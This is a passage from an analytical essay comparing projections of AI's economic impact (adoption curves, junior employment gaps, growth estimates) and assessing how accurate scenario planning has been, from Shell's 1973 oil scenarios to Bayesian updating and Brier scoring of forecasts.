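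Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues the opposite, that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may never use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

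But the same essay reports that use of those models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Part of the lag therefore existed because people didn't bother to open a menu, and one product update fixed that. Redesigning a factory takes longer, and it isn't obvious whether adapting most office work to AI is more like redesigning a factory or updating a product.

An industry can also change without its slow organisations changing, if faster ones replace them. A new accounting firm that builds its work around AI agents has no old habits to unlearn, though it still needs licences and clients.

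Their fourth premise is about how AI learns. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Much of the knowledge in a company isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

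Some believers in rapid adoption, such as Sarma and colleagues, argue that sufficiently capable AI would adapt to each organisation and learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits on adoption are outside the technology. Improving a model's design does not make a regulator vote sooner, for example. This is their best argument, but they seem less sure of it than their main text suggests. They write there that their thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself, but concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens.

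The fifth premise is that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but exams reward memorised knowledge, so the score is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to measure actual use instead, which seems right and is also the fairest way to test their own conclusion.

A slow start doesn't prove much by itself, though. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. An S-curve that takes 40 years and one that takes five both begin with few users, so the steepness of the curve matters more than its slow start.

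### How fast American firms are adopting AI

The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

That is enough to estimate roughly how steep the adoption curve is. On a standard S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. Here it rose from 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22 to 0.22 / 0.78 ≈ 0.28, a growth rate of about 46% a year. At that rate, going from 10% of firms to 90% would take almost 12 years, because the ratio has to grow 81-fold (from 1/9 to 9). Chen's model of a crisis like Citrini's allows 2.2 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, though their last stage requires much more than a firm's first use of AI.

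The same growth rate can be applied to the Anthropic Institute's model, which also uses S-curves. In that model, people use AI for 10% of the work it can affect in mid-2026. If the ratio of that work done with AI to that done without it grew by 46% a year, the share done with AI would reach about 29% by 2030, roughly halfway between the modest scenario (20%) and the substantial one (40%).

Two survey readings are weak evidence, and the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. The Census figure doesn't change when a firm that used AI only to draft advertisements starts using it to run its whole accounts department. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 57% of the firms using AI in late 2025 used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two-thirds used it to help people with tasks.

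Firms' own forecasts aren't much help either. Firms in the Census survey expected the share to reach 22% within six months, which was close to the actual figure. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years. The surveys may cover different kinds of firms, but managers may also be bad at predicting adoption.

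Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, but it would also appear early in a productivity J-curve, in which companies first pay to reorganise and later earn the money back. Competition could also force companies to pass the savings on to customers, so AI could raise output without raising profits. The McKinsey figures count against Citrini's timing, because in the memo companies cut staff in 2026 as AI saves them money immediately, and those savings should show up in profits.

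### More code than software

AI's effects should be easiest to see in programming, since programmers adopted AI early and both *AI 2027* and the Citrini memo begin with programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

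A simple bottleneck could produce these numbers. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the time it used to, so a team can make about 30% more of them. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could make only 56% more. The 36% is chosen to fit, so this doesn't prove that bottlenecks are the cause. Programmers may also be writing code that nobody needs.

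The result supports the Anthropic Institute's assumption that tasks mostly complement each other. It is hard to reconcile with Citrini's crisis scenario, which depends on companies replacing the software they buy, although copies that companies build for their own staff would never appear in public downloads. The result is less relevant to *AI 2027*, in which AI eventually takes over the rest of the research too.

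### The missing junior jobs

The most worrying labour-market finding is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*).

This gap is relative, so it doesn't necessarily mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. The gap would also be about 19% if employment grew by 10% among the peers and fell by 11% in the exposed jobs, since 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

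Weak hiring has other possible explanations. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) describes research by Frank and co-authors, who doubt that companies could automate hundreds of thousands of jobs within months. They blame higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. A general hiring slowdown would also hurt young people most, because older workers already have jobs. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that American job creation was near zero in 2025. Labour force growth was also near zero, so part of the weakness may have come from a shortage of new workers.

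If interest rates and over-hiring caused the gap, it should shrink as rates fall and technology companies finish correcting their staffing, and it should be small in exposed jobs outside the technology industry, such as customer service. If AI caused it, the gap should keep growing in all exposed jobs and gradually reach people in their thirties. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the 19% figure alone doesn't show how much.

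If AI is responsible, the pattern fits GO-Science's Slow Burn and the IMF's slower scenario, in which employers keep experienced staff and stop hiring beginners. It doesn't fit the Citrini memo, in which well-paid mid-career workers lose their jobs first. A labour ministry that waits for mass layoffs could miss the pattern, because layoffs don't include graduates who were never hired.

The national productivity figures are no clearer. In February, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Revised data showed that the US added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. But in early 2026 growth was slower and hiring was stronger, the reverse of the pattern he had cited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the economy-wide evidence "early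 and mixed".

### Growth estimates on one scale

Estimates of AI's effect on economic growth look even further apart than they are, because some give a total after ten years and others give a rate for a single year. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, convert several of them to annual rates.

At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American GDP by a total of 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years. The midpoint is about 1.25%, or 0.12 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that widespread adoption could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI automates all work over 20 years and growth reaches 18% a year.

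The 18% is the annual growth rate at the end of the process. O'Neill and colleagues assume that growth rises in a straight line from about 2% to 18%, so it averages about 6% over the first ten years. That average is 4 points above the trend, a fairer figure than the 18% to compare with the other ten-year projections.

The Anthropic Institute's totals also need converting. The model already counts small gains from AI before mid-2026, and the table leaves these out.

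| Estimate | Stated result | Extra growth per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US GDP about 1.25% higher after ten years | 0.12 |
| Anthropic Institute, modest | US GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 | 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP 7% higher after ten years | 0.7 |
| Chicago economists, rapid progress | US growth of 3.5% in 2045–2049, compared with 2.0% if progress is slow | 1.5 |
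| Anthropic Institute, substantial | US GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 | 2.1 |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth of 18% a year after 20 years | 4 on average in the first decade, 16 at the end |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | US GDP 32.4% higher in 2030 | 8.1 |

The modest scenario's total is only slightly above Acemoglu's, but the economy reaches it much sooner, so the annual effect is more than twice as large. Even the modest scenario is therefore optimistic about growth by Acemoglu's estimate.

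The Anthropic Institute's model can show, for its own scenarios, how much of this range comes from what AI can do and how much from how widely people use it. The productivity gain in the model depends on m × d × a, where m is the share of work AI can affect, d is the share of that work people do with AI, and a is the gain each time they use it.

| | Modest | Extreme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: work AI can affect (m) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
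| Capability: gain each time (a) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Adoption: share people do with AI (d) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Product | 0.012 | 0.24 | 20 |

Capability accounts for a factor of 2.5 × 2.7 ≈ 6.7 and adoption for a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, about 63% of the gap comes from capability and 37% from adoption. If the GDP gain grows roughly in line with the product, the modest scenario's gain would be about 5% with the extreme scenario's adoption alone and about 11% with its capability alone, compared with 32% with both.

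The split between capability and adoption depends on what counts as capability. The gain from each use of AI also depends on whether a company has reorganised its work around AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as part of adoption. Counting that factor as adoption instead of capability reverses the result, and adoption then accounts for about 69% of the gap.

The published estimates don't allow such an exact division. O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the range to AGI, which AI researchers anticipate and most economists don't. But AGI can't explain the difference between Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs' estimates, since neither assumes it. Goldman Sachs' figure is more than five times Acemoglu's, and Korinek and Suh's figure for the first decade is about six times Goldman Sachs'. Assumptions about adoption and the gain per task therefore seem to matter about as much as the arrival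 of AGI. Korinek and Suh's model also includes full adoption, so the sixfold difference isn't due to capability alone.

### Who decides the policy response

The headline results are also hard to compare because the projections treat governments so differently. Generous unemployment benefits would probably lower unemployment in the Citrini memo, since people would keep spending and companies would have less reason to cut staff. They would not lower it in Anthropic's model, because weak spending can't cause job losses there.

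Policy also determines part of the adoption lag. The IMF's slower scenario, for example, includes restrictions on AI. A finance minister who reads that scenario as a forecast of how long she has to prepare would mistake the effects of her own government's decisions for a property of the technology.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) focuses on policy across a range of long-term scenarios. The Anthropic Institute's model would benefit from a similar treatment of policy. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the options for unprecedented unemployment include a basic income and ways of giving the public a share of companies' equity, though the company says it is less certain what would work in that case.

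Anthropic also thinks governments should consider paying or otherwise encouraging firms to manage displacement gradually if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. In the model, if such a policy cut d in the extreme scenario from 60% to 40%, AI would have automated 18% of all work by 2030 instead of 27%. But the country would also give up about a third of the extra GDP it could have used to support people who lost their jobs.

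## How accurate scenario-based projections have been

Because the seven projections disagree widely, it would help to know how accurate similar projections have been. Accuracy can mean that events followed the scenario, that its stated probabilities matched how often things happened, or that people made better decisions because of it. A scenario can be accurate in one of these senses but not another. For example, a law firm that avoids a long office lease because a scenario predicts AI will cut its hiring still saves money if a recession cuts it instead.

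### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to Shell. According to strategy+business, the company's planners warned its top managers in advance of the 1973 energy crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union.

The 1973 oil crisis is the most famous of these. Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States that autumn and cut production. By January 1974 the price of a barrel had risen from $2.90 to $11.65, according to Federal Reserve History's *Oil Shock of 1973-74*.

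Shell's planners presented six scenarios to top management in September 1972. In three of them, the oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the oil companies. Wack explains that the planners based these three on what each producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so pumping more oil would only exchange a valuable resource for bank deposits that inflation would erode. The other three scenarios assumed that there would be enough oil, and the planners included them largely to show managers how implausible that was.

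The planners were right about the pressure in the market but wrong about the date and the trigger. They expected the shock to follow a negotiation, but it followed a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours and came about two years earlier than projected. They also underestimated the price of oil. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) reports that the highest price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15, in a scenario called "Energy Crisis". A year later the actual price was nearly twice that.

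Even so, the scenarios were much better than Shell's earlier forecast. In January 1971, the company's planners had not imagined a price above $2.75 by 1975. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, recalls privately guessing $10–12, but he published that recollection half a century later.

Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes that oil companies other than Shell also warned governments about shortages. Madureira, who studied whether analysts could have foreseen the shock, credits Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and the American diplomat James Akins with predictions that "almost succeeded".

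By 1973, Wack's team had mostly stopped using alternative futures. It regarded a steep price rise during the 1970s as certain and dropped the scenarios in which there was enough oil. It kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years later, only to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The best-known success of scenario planning was therefore close to an ordinary forecast without a date. Much of the credit should go to the analysis of what the oil producers wanted, which the planners could have used just as well in a forecast.

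The rest of Shell's record is mixed. In January 1977 the planners picked solar panels as the most likely challenger to coal and nuclear power, but expected no major effect before the first few decades of the 21st century, which was a good prediction. A year earlier they had expected nuclear power to approach 50% of electricity generation by 1990, but its worldwide share has never come close to that. A list of successes like the one in strategy+business can't show how often the method works, because it leaves out the failures.

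### Whether Shell made better decisions

Wack thought the 1972 scenarios had failed to change behaviour in much of Shell, where no more than a third of the critical decision centres acted on them. He claimed more success for the 1973 version, which he had designed around managers' concerns, but the embargo began that October and would have persuaded most managers anyway.

Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced decisions. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that the method gained its legitimacy through the growing "thought leadership" industry of the late 20th century. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook also questions whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's strategy. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show they did, and that British government archives suggest they influenced how Prime Minister Edward Heath responded to the crisis.

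Turnbull's archival evidence is persuasive, but a scenario can influence a decision without improving it. Jimmy Davidson, the head of Shell's planning group, recalled that his team's work had "resulted directly" in the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. These included a half share in the reactor company Gulf General Atomics, bought in 1973. By 1981 Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and it sold its share back.

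Other decisions turned out better. In 1975, Shell's chemicals division was considering a major expansion because sales were recovering. Jefferson says the scenario work helped him convince its planners that customers were only restocking. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its excess oil in 1981 before prices collapsed, while other oil companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war.

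Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that the company's scenarios had missed some major developments. Like the other cases, this study can't show what Shell would have done without scenarios, because it followed only one company.

A controlled study can test whether scenarios lead to better decisions than conventional forecasts do. For example, researchers could give 100 randomly chosen managers a set of scenarios and another 100 a conventional forecast, then ask all of them to choose between the same investments. If 60 managers in the first group and 45 in the second chose an investment that held up well under later events, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points. That would be fairly good evidence that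 scenarios help with choices on paper, but weaker evidence that they change how managers see their business over several years, as Wack wanted.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Experiments have tested more directly how stories affect probability estimates. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) argue that people can find a story more likely than one of its parts because they judge probability partly by resemblance, and several events together can fit their idea of how the world works better than one event alone.

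*Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in July 1982 with 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that suspension would also occur. The second group's estimates were systematically higher, according to *Burdensome Details*.

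This can't be right, because an invasion is only one possible reason for a suspension. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance, and half of all invasions would lead to a suspension. The chance of both is 1%. If other causes, such as a spy scandal or a clash at sea, add another 1%, the total chance of a suspension is 2%, twice the chance of the detailed story.

But no analyst in this experiment contradicted themselves, since each saw only one statement. Reading about the invasion may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low. A scenario can therefore improve a forecast by drawing attention to a neglected cause, as long as the forecaster then raises the estimate for the outcome in general and doesn't attribute the whole increase to that one scenario.

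In another experiment, participants could win $25 by betting on a sequence of coloured die faces. One option was identical to another except for a green face added at the front. The longer sequence can appear only if the shorter one does, yet many people bet on the longer one. They could hardly have misunderstood the word "probability", because they only had to try to win the money.

Detail had the opposite effect in the "three miracles" scenario from Wack's team, making the story less convincing because the planners had put numbers on its conditions. The scenario listed everything that would have to go right for oil to remain plentiful. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of having the necessary reserves. If there were three regions with independent chances, all three would have enough only 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

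The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who worked through a set of scenarios tended to raise their estimates for too many of them, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50%, 30% and 20% for three possible outcomes and ends with 55%, 40% and 30%, which total 125%. Dividing each by 1.25 gives 44%, 32% and 24%, which at least add up to 100%. A department that uses scenarios should check the total, because each scenario can seem reasonable by itself.

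Tetlock's research also found that expert predictions became less accurate the further away the events were. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), the research had no data on whether forecasting more than three to five years ahead is futile. Most of its forecasts concerned events up to 2003, so it offers little guidance on forecasts like those in the Chicago survey, which run to 2050.

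### The record on AI

Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting in early 2026 but could not measure the accuracy of forecasts of AGI's arrival, because none had come due. Their review cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

Forecasters can build a track record on shorter questions, such as next year's score on a test, but good calibration on those may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive. It's also unclear how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding.

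Agreement between forecasters is reassuring only if they reach their conclusions independently. Suppose five forecasters each have a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about 0.2% of the time. If they all rely on the same graph, all five could be wrong 30% of the time. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. They also warn that a single team or individual usually builds each influential model, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce these models.

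The tests that forecasters rely on can also have this problem. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

Shell's planners weren't neutral either. Turnbull argues that the company promoted energy conservation partly to protect itself from nationalisation, and *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) describes the scenarios as a strategic response to the oil producers' arguments and to warnings about the limits of growth. An interested party can be right, as Shell largely was in 1972, but someone without the same interest should check its reasoning.

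Experts have often underestimated AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has found that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. But respondents to the survey about AI in 2025 overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified.

A good record of forecasting AI capability is weak evidence that someone can forecast how institutions will respond. Capability forecasters can extend long series of test scores and computing power, but no such series exists for a bar association's vote or a bank's decision to tighten lending. *AI 2027* did better on capability than on institutions. Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence from trends in computing power as highly robust. They rate the robustness of economic forecasts as low, because the disciplines involved don't agree and nobody knows how quickly AI will spread.

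In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, and the second was 48 years earlier. Forecasts that change this much between surveys are a poor basis for long-term planning, such as designing a pension system.

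Even people who use AI can misjudge how it affects their work. In METR's trial, early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers down, but the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the trial shows why a manager's impression of an AI system is weak evidence of its effect on output.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Like most of the Chicago survey's conditional forecasts, the one in the legal example may never be tested. If the system doesn't go on sale in time, neither the forecaster who said 60% nor a colleague who said 95% can be scored. Forecasters can therefore make dramatic claims about what would follow from a very unlikely condition with little risk to their reputations.

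Scenarios without probabilities are even harder to score. Shell's January 1976 book contained both the high expectation for nuclear power and a "nuclear disappointment" case with more demand for coal and oil, so readers could find a passage that matched whatever happened to nuclear power. If a set of scenarios covers every possible outcome, one of them will always match, so a match is not evidence of accuracy.

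Numbers make scenarios easier to check, even when there are no probabilities. Shell wrote down $6.15 as its highest oil price, so anyone could see a year later that all its scenarios had been too low. If the planners had written only that oil would become "much more expensive", they would seem to have been right.

Defenders of the method reply that it shouldn't be judged by its accuracy. Wilkinson and Kupers wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's style of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". A planning exercise can reasonably have other goals, but if wrong scenarios don't count against the method, Shell's success in anticipating the 1973 oil shock can't count as evidence for it.

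### Dated questions for each scenario

Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts by writing several scenarios and attaching a group of forecasting questions to each. The answers, which arrive over the following months or years, show which scenario events are following. Scoblic and Tetlock, quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), argue that scenarios often give a view of the future that is too broad to be useful, while forecasts often give one that is too narrow.

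The questions have to be precise. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on this approach, recommends the "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

Forecasters can then calculate a Brier score, which measures how far their probabilities were from what happened. One common version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no". An 80% forecast scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the event happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. According to the slides, the best 2% of participants in a large forecasting tournament averaged 0.25 in the first year.

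A question can help distinguish between scenarios only if its likely answer differs between them. The IMF's two workshop scenarios contain the same AI and differ only in how quickly people adopt it, so no one could tell from AI test scores which one was happening.

Suppose an official is comparing two scenarios for American office work. In "Fast Replacement", companies lay off experienced staff in large numbers by 2029. In "Fewer Beginners", they keep their experienced staff and hire fewer graduates. She initially gives the first a 20% chance and the second an 80% chance, and chooses three indicators. The probabilities in the table are her invented estimates.

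| Question | Chance of "yes" in Fast Replacement | Chance of "yes" in Fewer Beginners | Ratio if "yes" | Ratio if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least 30% of US firms tell the Census Bureau in December 2027 that they use AI? | 75% | 25% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Is unemployment among office workers at least 4.0% on average in the last quarter of 2027? | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 0.47 |
| Do at least 45% of companies in McKinsey's 2027 survey report an effect on operating profit? | 70% | 35% | 2.0 | 0.46 |

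The ratio for "yes" divides the first probability by the second. For "no", it divides the two chances of a "no". For unemployment, that is 40% / 85% ≈ 0.47. Bayes' rule gives the new odds between the scenarios:

new odds = old odds × ratio for each answer.

The official's starting odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If AI use passes 30%, unemployment stays below 4.0% and the profit figure passes 45%, the new odds are

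0.25 × 3.0 × 0.47 × 2.0 ≈ 0.71,

and the chance of Fast Replacement is 0.71 / (1 + 0.71) ≈ 41%. It has doubled, even though the indicator most closely tied to layoffs pointed the other way. If all three answers had been "yes", it would have risen to 86%.

This calculation assumes that, within each scenario, the answer to one question doesn't change the probabilities of the others. That is doubtful here, because companies that use AI more are also more likely to report an effect on profits. If the official already knows that AI use is high, she might give the profit figure an 80% chance of passing 45% in Fast Replacement and a 60% chance in Fewer Beginners. The ratio is then only 1.33, and the final chance of Fast Replacement is 32%. If she treated ten measures of adoption as independent, she could become nearly certain from what is really one piece of evidence.

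The questions also let us score her forecasts before we know which scenario happens. Her overall probability that AI use would pass 30% was 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%. The same calculation gives 24% for unemployment and 42% for profits. With the answers "yes", "no" and "yes", her Brier scores are 0.85, 0.12 and 0.67. They average about 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.50 she would have scored by answering 50% every time.

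Three questions are far too few to judge her by, though, and even ten are not enough. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven happen, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But if each event really had a 50% chance, seven or more would still happen 17% of the time. A department would need dozens of questions, preferably with answers that don't all depend on the same recession or new model.

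Bayes' rule also compares only the scenarios the official wrote down. An ordinary recession could push office workers' unemployment above 4.0%, and her calculation would count this as strong evidence for Fast Replacement. She should therefore add a recession scenario and a question that distinguishes it from the others, such as whether unemployment among construction workers has risen too.
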